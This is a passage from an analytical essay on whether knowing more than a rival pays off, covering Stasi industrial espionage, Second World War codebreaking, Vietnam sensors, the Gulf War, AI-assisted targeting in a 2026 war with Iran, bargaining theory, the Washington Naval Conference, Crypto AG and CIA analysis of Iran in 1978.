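Unlike Renaissance, West German companies failed to keep their knowledge from their rivals. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran a network of informants inside these companies, and many of the informants were engineers or had science degrees. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists 189,725 items that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to measure what the stolen knowledge was worth.

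They sorted the items into 16 industries by keyword and found that when an East German industry received more information, its productivity gap with its western counterpart narrowed over the next three years. A typical increase in the flow of information (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points, measured in logarithms. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. The benefit was largest in industries already close to the western level, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to use knowledge from others.

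The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up, or fall behind, for other reasons. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked separately at information predicted from where informants were already working in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced their placement. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one. They also tested whether the Stasi's information predicted changes in 18 other countries' productivity relative to West Germany's. It should not have, and they found almost no sign that it did.

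The overall effect is less certain. In 1989 West German productivity was 189 per cent higher than East German productivity. The 2017 version estimated that without espionage this gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, which would make the ratio of East to West German productivity about 2 per cent lower. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that the ratio would have been 13.3 per cent lower, about six times the earlier estimate. The evidence also comes from only 16 industries in a planned economy, and statisticians had to reconstruct that economy's output after reunification.

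In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the effect was large even in the earlier version. West German productivity was 416 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1989, and would have been 562 per cent higher without espionage. Two decades of intensive theft kept East Germany from falling much further behind, but West German electronics firms were still about five times as productive. A rival can steal documents and samples far more easily than it can acquire the suppliers, equipment and experience needed to use them.

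#### The cost to East German research

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the working paper, greater reliance on espionage led to significantly fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson's main estimates hold patenting constant, so they leave out whatever the lost research would have contributed. Patents had no measurable effect on the productivity gap in those estimates, but the estimates measure effects only three years ahead. Research can take much longer to pay off, so this result does not show that the loss was minor.

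The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure. She argued that good science needs openness, which the Stasi's secrecy prevented, and that East German innovation suffered as more and more resources went into stealing technology. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success. The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. East Germany was probably more productive in 1989 than it would have been without spies, but its rulers had wanted it to lead the world in computing, and it did not come close. Meyersson, quoted by the website OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for leading the world.

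Copying takes time. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, a large East German optics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. An informant codenamed Joker did not obtain the technology until September 1988, and East German engineers still had to learn how to make the chip.

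## Has better intelligence won wars?

East Germany's spies wanted technology, but in wartime intelligence services mostly want to know where the enemy is and what he plans to do. Historians disagree about how much this knowledge helps. Much of the dispute concerns the Second World War, when the Allies read many of their enemies' most secret messages.

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and later co-wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. "Ultra" was the codename for the intelligence the codebreakers produced from the more important enemy ciphers. In *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) said he thought the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, but much later.

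Hinsley argued that in the summer of 1942 only Ultra kept Rommel's army from overrunning Egypt, and that losing Egypt would have delayed the conquest of North Africa by at least a year. He also argued that without Ultra, German submarines would have sunk so many ships that the Allies could not have invaded France in 1944. He concluded that the Normandy landing might have been delayed until 1946.

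The Normandy planners recorded what they believed before the landing, which makes this part of Hinsley's argument easier to test. They listed 58 German divisions in the west, and Hinsley found only two errors that affected the fighting. The planners did not know exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was, which he considered decisive in the failure to take Caen in the first two days. They also missed a good infantry division on the coast, which held up the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. The Allies had trouble where their intelligence was wrong, which suggests that the rest of it helped. But both divisions were strong and would have caused trouble even if the planners had expected them.

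Hinsley's estimate for the war as a whole is less secure. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports that he thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two. But a later landing might not have delayed victory, because the Soviet army might have defeated Germany alone, or the United States might have used the atomic bomb it had by July 1945. Hinsley raised both possibilities and said that not even counterfactual historians could settle them.

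The military historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that fighting decides wars and that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge" (quoted in Warner's review of the book). Keegan's best evidence is a set of battles in which the better-informed side lost or nearly lost. Warner replies that hardly any historian of intelligence disagrees with the general point, and that Keegan leaves out the intelligence national leaders use to set policy. A critic at the Hoover Institution objects that Keegan's case studies stop with the Second World War, just when intelligence became more important than ever.

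David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" and thought it helped defenders most, because they have to know where an attack will come, while the attacker can choose the time and place. Kahn noted that between the wars Poland broke the German Enigma cipher machine and the United States broke Japan's main diplomatic one, while Hitler, who was planning to attack, never united his half-dozen codebreaking agencies. But some of the most successful uses of intelligence were in attacks, including the Normandy landing.

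Hinsley, Keegan and Kahn all thought the Allies would have beaten Germany without their lead in intelligence, so none of them supports the strong form of the theory for the war as a whole. *Intelligence in War* (Elder, 2006), an article in the CIA's journal, comes closer to supporting it. The article uses five battles to argue that smaller and worse-equipped forces can win when their leaders have accurate intelligence. The better-informed side won all five, so the battles show that this can happen but not how often it does.

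### Midway

One of Elder's five battles is Midway, in June 1942. Japan's navy was stronger than America's in the Pacific. Its commander, Admiral Yamamoto, planned to attack Midway, a small atoll north-west of Hawaii. He expected the American carriers to come to defend it, giving him a chance to destroy them.

By early May American codebreakers had worked out which Japanese ships were taking part, where they were gathering and when they would sail. They did not know the target, which the Japanese called "AF" in their messages. Some officers expected an attack on Hawaii or the West Coast. The codebreakers suspected Midway, so they had the base there announce in an uncoded message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Japanese reported in a message that AF was short of water.

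Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, inferred that the Japanese carriers would approach from the north-west. He told Admiral Nimitz this and predicted the bearing, distance and time at which American aircraft would find them on 4 June. Nimitz later told Layton that the prediction was off by five minutes, five degrees and five miles. Few cases in military history offer such a precise forecast.

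Nimitz could act on the intelligence because he had ships to send. The carrier *Yorktown* had come back badly damaged from an earlier battle, but the dockyard at Pearl Harbor patched her up in about three days, which gave him three carriers waiting north-east of Midway. Yamamoto had spread his much larger fleet over a vast area, and only four of his carriers were within reach. Counting the aircraft based on Midway, the Americans had about 360 planes and the Japanese carriers about 250. Intelligence let the weaker navy fight in a place where it was not weaker, so its victory was less remarkable than if a small force had beaten a large one.

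Even so, the Americans nearly lost. Their torpedo bombers attacked first, scored no hits and suffered heavy losses. A large group of dive-bombers reached the expected position and found empty sea. Its leader, Wade McClusky, kept searching as fuel ran low, then sighted a lone Japanese destroyer hurrying to rejoin the fleet and followed its course. Dive-bombers then fatally damaged the carriers *Akagi*, *Kaga* and *Soryu* within minutes. The Americans sank a fourth, *Hiryu*, after its aircraft had crippled the American carrier *Yorktown*, which later sank. In his review of Keegan's book, Carr mentions the chance sighting of the destroyer as one reason Midway was not a complete intelligence victory.

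Keegan concluded that if McClusky had shown a little less intuition at Midway, or the Japanese commander more resolution, the American carriers would have burned instead of the Japanese ones. Elder replies that without the decrypts the carriers would not have been there to benefit from any luck. These claims are compatible, because better intelligence can greatly improve the odds while the result still depends on chance events, such as McClusky spotting a destroyer's wake.

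The advantage the United States gained at Midway outlasted its intelligence lead. Japan changed its code on 28 May, a week before the battle, but Nimitz already had the information he needed, and the new code could not undo the loss of four Japanese carriers. Midway therefore meets all four conditions. However, the advantage lasted in large part because of American industry. Elder notes that the United States had thirteen more carriers under construction, so the balance would probably have turned against Japan eventually even if Nimitz had lost.

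### The Battle of the Atlantic

The Allies gained, lost and regained access to the U-boats' messages during the years-long Atlantic campaign, so historians can compare periods with and without this access. They cannot tell from a single battle what would have happened without the decrypts.

Bletchley broke the German navy's Enigma cipher in early June 1941 and began to steer convoys around the waiting U-boats. U-boats had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, but they averaged 120,000 from July to December. At the earlier rate, they would have sunk about 970,000 more tons. Hinsley cites a higher estimate of 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, which allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

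Rerouting accounted for only part of this. Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean during those months. Hinsley counts the move as an effect of Ultra too, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there. From September the American navy also escorted some convoys.

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a more complex version of Enigma, and Bletchley could not read it until 13 December. The monthly losses below, from Stephen Roskill's official history *The War at Sea*, cover sinkings by submarines in all oceans.

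| Month | Allied reading of the U-boat cipher | Ships sunk | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | Yes | 62 | 327,000 |
| February 1942 | No | 85 | 476,000 |
| November 1942 | No | 119 | 729,000 |
| December 1942 | From the 13th | 60 | 331,000 |
| January 1943 | Yes, with delays | 37 | 203,000 |
| February 1943 | Yes, with delays | 63 | 359,000 |
| March 1943 | Interrupted for nine days | 108 | 627,000 |
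| May 1943 | Yes, with delays | 50 | 265,000 |

Losses rose by almost half when the Allies lost access and fell by more than 70 per cent between November and January, as they regained it. But other things changed at the same times.

In early 1942 many U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where brightly lit towns silhouetted merchant ships. These ships sailed alone, so rerouting convoys could not have saved them. The autumn is a better test of codebreaking's effect, because by then the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes, and Hinsley attributes the huge rise in losses there to the unreadable cipher. But Germany's operational U-boat fleet also more than doubled during the year, and in November the Allied landings in North Africa drew escorts away from the Atlantic. Losses had already begun to fall in December before Bletchley could have affected them, and in January severe storms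 made it hard for U-boats to attack.

Meanwhile the Germans were reading Allied messages. Early in 1942 their naval codebreakers began to break the cipher that the British, Americans and Canadians used for convoys. At their best they read about 80 per cent of the messages they intercepted in it, though only about a tenth in time to use. The Allies lost their intelligence on the U-boats in the same month or so that the Germans gained intelligence on the convoys. Because both changed together, the comparison is a weaker test of Allied codebreaking alone. It is a better test of the theory, though, which concerns the gap between the two sides' models. The Allies replaced the cipher in June 1943, after they decrypted German messages and found the contents of their own convoy messages in them.

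In March 1943, the Allies were unable to read the U-boats' encrypted messages for about nine days, and U-boats sank 22 ships from two convoys in the middle of the month. Hinsley nevertheless attributes the month's losses to the number of U-boats, which by then was too large for rerouted convoys to avoid them all.

Two months later Germany withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic. The Allies now had long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean, better radar, and groups of escorts free to hunt submarines. Their codebreaking had not improved nearly enough since February to explain the withdrawal. Hinsley credits Ultra alone for the success of rerouting, but says the offensive of 1943 would have been impossible without the aircraft, radar and escorts. Carr reports that Keegan similarly called intelligence one factor among many.

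In 1941 Allied intelligence met the first three conditions, since the Allies used decrypts to predict where the U-boats would be, ships could change course to avoid them, and Germany sank fewer ships. Germany then responded with a new cipher and more U-boats, so the lead did not last. But the ships that intelligence had saved kept carrying supplies, and the Allies used the months they had gained to build the escorts and aircraft that defeated the U-boats in 1943.

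### Crete

In May 1941 the British knew early enough to prepare how Germany planned to attack Crete. Decrypted German messages described an assault by parachutists and gliders, followed by troops landing at captured airfields and from the sea. General Bernard Freyberg had more than 40,000 British, Commonwealth and Greek troops to meet about 22,000 Germans. German intelligence had at first estimated the garrison at about 5,000.

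The Germans attacked on 20 May and suffered very heavy losses. That night the New Zealand battalion defending Maleme airfield withdrew from the hill above it, because its commander had lost contact with his forward companies and wrongly believed the enemy had overrun them. German transport aircraft began landing reinforcements at the airfield the next day, and by 1 June the island had fallen.

The defenders had little besides men and rifles. Many had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, vehicles or radios, and the last British fighters had left the island the day before the attack. German bombers could therefore hit anything that moved by day, including troops trying to retake the airfield.

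Freyberg may also have misunderstood the intelligence he received. The historian Antony Beevor argued that he misread a decrypt and kept troops on the coast to meet a seaborne invasion that was never the main threat. Freyberg's son Paul argued instead that the rules protecting Ultra had stopped his father from moving more troops to Maleme, because he could not act on decrypts unless another source confirmed them. If Paul Freyberg was right, protecting the secret contributed to the British defeat.

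According to Sheppard's *Book Review*, Keegan thought Crete fell because the Germans outfought its defenders. The battle is strong evidence that foreknowledge does not guarantee victory, even for a defender, whom Kahn expected to benefit most. It clearly fails the second condition, action, but the warning still had some value. Hinsley thought it made the German success a Pyrrhic victory. Germany lost about 4,000 men killed or missing, and Hitler never again approved a large airborne assault. That may have made Malta somewhat safer, since Germany might otherwise have attacked it in the same way.

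### What did the sensors count in Vietnam?

Codebreaking at Midway and Bletchley revealed the enemy's intentions. In Vietnam, the United States tried to gain a similar advantage by measuring enemy activity.

From 1967, American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. In this programme, Igloo White, aircraft relayed the signals to computers in Thailand. Analysts there estimated where trucks were heading and sent bombers to attack them. The programme was probably the most ambitious attempt until then to monitor a battlefield with machines.

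The Air Force said it had destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in Laos in the dry season of 1970–71. Senate staff reported in 1971 that the previous year's claims far exceeded the number of trucks American officials believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Analysts usually could not see the wrecks, so they counted a truck as destroyed if a strike met certain criteria, such as causing a fire or a secondary explosion. The North Vietnamese also learned to fool the sensors, for instance by playing recordings of truck engines.

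The Americans needed to know how many supplies were getting through. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with several divisions and hundreds of tanks, and many of its supplies had come down the trail. The Americans had collected a great deal of data but had not learned what their enemy could still do, so the programme failed the first condition, prediction.

The count of enemy dead, which American commanders used to track progress in a war without front lines, was also unreliable. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam for *The War Managers* (1977), only 2 per cent called the body count a valid measure, and 61 per cent said that units often inflated it. Officers had a reason to inflate the number because their careers depended on it. Collecting more inflated counts could not make the picture more accurate, just as more photographs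 did not help the staff whose enemy had manipulated what they showed.

### Information superiority in the Gulf War

In 1991 better sensors seemed to deliver what their advocates had promised in Vietnam. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had satellites, radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground, and satellite navigation in a desert with few landmarks. Iraq had hardly any aerial reconnaissance and failed to notice two army corps moving far to the west to attack its flank. About 240 coalition troops died in action, fewer than one in 3,000.

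Many American strategists concluded that information would decide future wars. In a 1996 article quoted by the Hoover Institution, Joseph Nye and William Owens wrote that the country that best led the information revolution "will be more powerful than any other". Owens had recently retired as the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces. Also in 1996, the Pentagon made "information superiority" the basis of its plans in *Joint Vision 2010*.

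Stephen Biddle, the military scholar who found that numbers and technology predict victory poorly, offered a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and some of the best Iraqi units stood and fought, yet they inflicted almost no losses. He argued that American technology alone could not explain this, because Marines with much older tanks also had very few losses. Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain it either, since other armies had fought badly without losing so lopsidedly.

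Biddle argued that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. In the Battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February, an American cavalry troop with nine tanks and a dozen lighter armoured vehicles came upon an Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm. In 23 minutes it destroyed 28 tanks without losing a vehicle. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat through blowing sand. But the Iraqis had also failed to post adequate lookouts ahead of their line, and had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed where the tanks were and did not stop American shells.

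Biddle then simulated the battle on a computer, changing one factor at a time. When the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their technology. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they give at least an estimate of what would have happened if the Iraqis had fought better. On Biddle's account, understanding more than the enemy helps most when the enemy's own mistakes make him easy to see and hit.

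The weakest part of the case for information superiority is the claim that its advantages last. The coalition kept what it had won in Kuwait, which has stayed free, but other enemies learned to hide. In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley, after concentrating aircraft, satellites and other sensors on a small area. Biddle later reported that this surveillance had found fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them.

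### AI and the war with Iran

The best-documented military use of AI for analysis is the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and the software suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike each one. Language models help analysts search the data and look for patterns. Anthropic supplied these models at the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

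According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using the system matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data.

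This saves time and staff, but it does not show that the picture is more accurate. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of dead at 156, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts it at more than 170. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on an inquiry's early findings told CNN the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

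An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site, which the United States had listed as a naval facility, was changing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets, partly because the systems involved did not communicate. Maven's main purpose is to bring scattered data together, so this was a failure at the task where it should have helped most.

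It remains unclear how much AI contributed to the mistake. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both may be right. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late November.

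An earlier case shows how better detection can go wrong. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. The software could detect the vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it to decide whether to strike.

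Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. Minimum deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so these figures cannot show that Maven caused the rise.

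Nobody has yet shown that the extra speed in Iran produced a strategic gain. The Arms Control Association reports that, by the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They also helped kill Iran's supreme leader on the first day, but his son replaced him. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

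Like the number of trucks in Vietnam, the number of targets hit does not measure what the enemy can still do. Maven clearly helped American forces act faster, but whether it improved their predictions is unknown. Iran's continued attacks suggest that any relative gain was too small to settle the war, though the war might have gone worse for the United States without Maven. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so finding more targets faster would have done little to end the war.

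## Has knowing more than the other side paid off in diplomacy?

Superior understanding should need fewer other strengths to pay off in diplomacy than in war. A negotiator who knows how much the other side will concede may only have to keep saying no until it offers that much, whereas a general who knows the enemy's plan still has to defeat him.

### What is it worth to know the other side's limit?

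Suppose a seller would accept any price above 60 for a painting, and a buyer would pay up to 100. They have 40 to divide. An even split means a price of 80 and a gain of 20 each. Economists often treat this as the natural outcome, and Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein justified it in different ways.

Suppose the seller sees a letter in which the buyer mentions her limit. He asks for 95 and refuses to go lower. If she accepts, his gain rises from 20 to 35. She gains 5 by accepting and nothing by leaving, so she should accept if she thinks he means it. If the buyer had discovered his limit instead, she could have offered 65 and gained 35.

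She might walk out anyway. If the probability of that is q, the seller gains 35(1 − q) on average, which is more than a guaranteed 20 only if q is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

A buyer who suspects that the seller has read her letter is more likely to walk out. An unsuspecting buyer may take his firmness as a sign that the painting is worth nearly 95 to him, but a suspicious one knows he would ask for 95 even if he would settle for 60. People also resent deliberate unfairness. In the experiment described in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, sellers were more likely to accept an unfair price if the buyer offering it did not know it was unfair. A suspicious buyer can even exploit the leak by writing a second letter that gives her limit as 75. If the seller believes it, he will settle for less than the even split.

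How much people exploit a known limit may also depend on who is bargaining. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same AI model bargain with each other as buyer and seller. They scored each result from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split (a price of 95 in the painting example would score 0.44). The agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed in one condition, and knew both sides' exact limits in another. Knowing the exact limits lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 but raised it from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Because both sides had the same information, the experiment does not measure the value of knowing more than the other side, but it suggests that some bargainers would use that advantage much less than others.

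### The Washington Naval Conference

At the Washington naval conference in 1921, the American delegates were in much the same position as the seller who had read the letter. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference on 12 November with a plan that would leave Japan 6 tons of capital ships, the largest warships, for every 10 American tons, but Japan insisted on 7.

On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegation telegram number 700, which Herbert Yardley's bureau had decoded and translated by 2 December. According to the US Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo wanted to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America, especially America". It authorised its delegates to accept the American ratio if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

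The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. Japan's preferred ratio would have given it 367,500. In the dispute over the ratio, the decrypts could therefore have helped the United States reduce Japan's allowance by at most 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

They may have won much less, because the American position did not change. Hughes had proposed the final ratio almost three weeks before he could have read telegram 700, so the decrypt could only have affected how long he held out for it. Without the decrypt, he might have offered a compromise between 6 and 7.

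Japan also had reasons to give way that had nothing to do with Yardley. Its economy was far smaller than America's, so it would probably have lost a shipbuilding race. Its wish to avoid a clash would have weakened its bargaining position even if Hughes had not known about it. In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific possessions, including Guam and the Philippines. The decrypts probably made Hughes more confident, but Japan's weakness and the concession on fortifications could explain the result without them.

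#### How long did the gain last?

The American lead faded within a few years. Telegraph companies became reluctant to hand over copies of messages, and budget cuts in 1924 forced Yardley to dismiss more than half his staff. The State Department withdrew its money in 1929, which closed the bureau. When the naval powers met again in London in 1930, the British were reading most of the messages between the delegations and their governments.

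Yardley, unemployed and short of money, published his tell-all, *The American Black Chamber*, in 1931. The book sold by the thousands in Japan, where one newspaper ran the headline "Treachery at the Washington Conference". The Foreign Ministry asked for 138 copies to warn its embassies and soon began to replace its hand-written codes with cipher machines. In October the US Navy reported that a foreign power, evidently Japan, had completely changed its systems. The Navy expected all its codebreakers to need at least two years to reconstruct them. According to the US Department of Defense history, the Army did not start work on the main diplomatic machine until 1936.

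The book may also have weakened the position the decrypts had helped to win. Many Japanese officials blamed Baron Shidehara for failing to change the code. He had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and was now foreign minister, and he was one of the leading Japanese politicians who favoured cooperation with America. The ratio, which Japan had accepted as a compromise, now looked like the result of a trick. But many Japanese naval officers had resented it from the start, and the army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 did far more to damage relations. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and it would probably have done so without Yardley's book.

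### Crypto AG

William Friedman, the Army cryptologist who took over Yardley's files in 1929, later helped start an operation that lasted much longer. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, a secret CIA history describes a "handshake deal" between Friedman and Boris Hagelin, the Swedish inventor who founded the Swiss company Crypto AG. Hagelin, who made cipher machines for governments, agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved.

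On 12 June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became the owners of Crypto, a maker of encryption machines, with half the shares each. They rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes. The CIA was sole owner from 30 June 1994, according to the website Crypto Museum, whose writers helped journalists investigate the operation. It sold the business in 2018. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that Crypto supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American states. The Soviet Union and China, America's main rivals, never bought the machines.

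*‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based on the CIA history, gives the fullest account of how the United States used the messages.

- **Camp David, 1978.** While President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel, American codebreakers read the messages that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, exchanged with Cairo.
- **The Tehran hostages, 1979–81.** Iranian militants held American embassy staff captive. The head of the NSA at the time said his agency could answer about 85 per cent of Carter's questions about how Iran's leaders were reacting.
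- **The Falklands War, 1982.** The United States passed intelligence about Argentina's armed forces to Britain.
- **The Berlin bombing, 1986.** Decrypted messages linked Libya to an attack on a nightclub that American soldiers used.

#### Why did it stay secret for so long?

The agencies hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein, and most of Crypto's employees did not know who owned the company. Customers lacked the expertise to find the weaknesses, and Switzerland's neutrality made a Swiss supplier look safe. Still, the secret nearly came out several times. In 1977 the NSA complained that it suddenly could not read Syria's diplomatic messages. A Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, had travelled to Damascus and fixed the machines, apparently without permission. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that the chief executive dismissed him, angering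 the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet.

The operation also survived considerable suspicion. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman and held him for nine months, and newspapers later published much of the story. Several countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Miller reports that Iran soon went back to buying the machines. The security expert Schneier writes in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that people had long known about the rigged equipment and only the documents were new. Buyers may keep using a suspect machine if they cannot build a better one and don't trust the alternatives either.

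#### What did it win?

Crypto AG gave the United States one of the longest intelligence leads on record, but it is hard to name a lasting strategic position that the United States gained from it. The best candidate is the peace between Egypt and Israel that followed from Camp David and has lasted for decades. Knowing what Sadat was telling Cairo could have helped Carter judge which proposals Sadat would accept. But nobody has shown that the decrypted messages changed any of the terms, and both countries had strong reasons of their own to make peace.

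The other cases are weaker. Iran held the hostages for 444 days, even though the Americans could read much of what its leaders were saying. Britain still holds the Falklands, but it had to send a fleet and an army to retake them. The evidence about Libya helped justify American air strikes, which won nothing permanent. The operation's benefits may have been mostly small improvements in many everyday decisions. These would leave little trace in the public record, so the absence of a clear victory is only modest evidence against the operation's value.

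### Why did the United States misread Iran?

Iran was one of Crypto's customers, but a government's secret messages are a poor guide to what its people will do. The United States also had a large embassy in Tehran and close ties to the Shah, Iran's pro-Western king. Yet in August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". A month later, according to Open Briefing, the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the Shah was likely to stay in power for another ten years, but he fled in January 1979.

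The CIA asked one of its staff and an outside political scientist who studied misperception to review its analysts' work. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) found that the analysts had started with the belief that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided, and had interpreted everything based on that belief, though they had seldom misread individual reports.

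Two of the analysts' assumptions were almost impossible to disprove in time. They expected the Shah to use force if the protests became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. If he held back, he might be unwilling to use force, or he might not need to yet. The analysts assumed he did not need to yet, so his restraint reassured them while the protests grew. An opposition that was still united could also split later. Only events large enough to shake the regime could have changed the analysts' minds, and by then a warning would have been too late to be much use.

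Devlin and Jervis also found that nobody at the CIA's analysis centre wrote a paper during the period that was mainly about whether the regime could fall. The daily reports concentrated on the latest events and rarely set out the evidence for and against a judgement or considered other explanations. Contradictory evidence arrived in small pieces over many months, so it was easy to miss how much of it there was. The review recommended making explicit predictions, because analysts who write down what they expect are more likely to notice when events contradict it.

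The analysts had detailed sources mainly on the elite. Iran's domestic politics had been a low priority for years, and they lacked information about how strongly ordinary Iranians felt. They also had little contact with outside experts, some of whom knew more about the opposition. The analysts concluded only in November 1978 that the Shah might fall. Better methods might have produced an earlier warning, but Devlin and Jervis doubted that it could have come much before September.

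Others put more of the blame on policymakers. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, argues that the Americans failed at prediction at first, but that reporting had improved by September 1978 and the White House still never reconsidered its support for the Shah. According to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979), a congressional panel reached a similar conclusion, and one analyst told it that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran".

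An accurate forecast might not have saved the Shah either, because the United States had limited control over events in Iran. Balzer suggests that the Americans could have pressed the Shah to share power with moderate opponents, but accepts that the moderates may have been too weak to hold off Ayatollah Khomeini's movement.

### Could good reporting make up for Venice's decline?

From 1268, Venetian law required ambassadors to report when they came home, and a decree of 1524 firmly established that they must also hand in a written copy. Most of these reports, called *relazioni*, covered the country, its ruler and court, and its attitude to other states, including Venice (De Vivo, 2011, *How to Read Venetian Relazioni*). Ambassadors delivered them in person to the city's rulers, sometimes speaking for more than three hours. New ambassadors could study the old reports before they left, so Venice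 kept much of what it had learned even though it replaced its envoys every two or three years. It also had more permanent embassies than any other European state.

The system had weaknesses. The reports were secret, but scribes sold copies, and publishers in several countries printed collections. In 1616 a Venetian envoy was astonished to find fourteen in the university library at Oxford. Ambassadors also used the reports to advance their careers, and their listeners did not always want to hear everything. When Carlo Contarini began to describe Martin Luther's religious practices, the doge, Venice's head of state, told him that was enough, and Contarini's written report did not mention religion.

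Venice's intelligence could still be excellent. In October 1569 a man who claimed to have escaped from Ottoman slavery warned the city that the Turks were storing munitions on the coast opposite Cyprus, then a Venetian colony. The Council of Ten, which was responsible for state security, tested his story by asking the governor of Cyprus to send spies and telling its envoy in Constantinople to question other slaves about him (Iordanou, 2022, *The secret service of Renaissance Venice*). Venice's ambassador to the Holy Roman Emperor had already sent a separate warning. The envoy confirmed that an invasion was coming, and Venice asked Spain for help.

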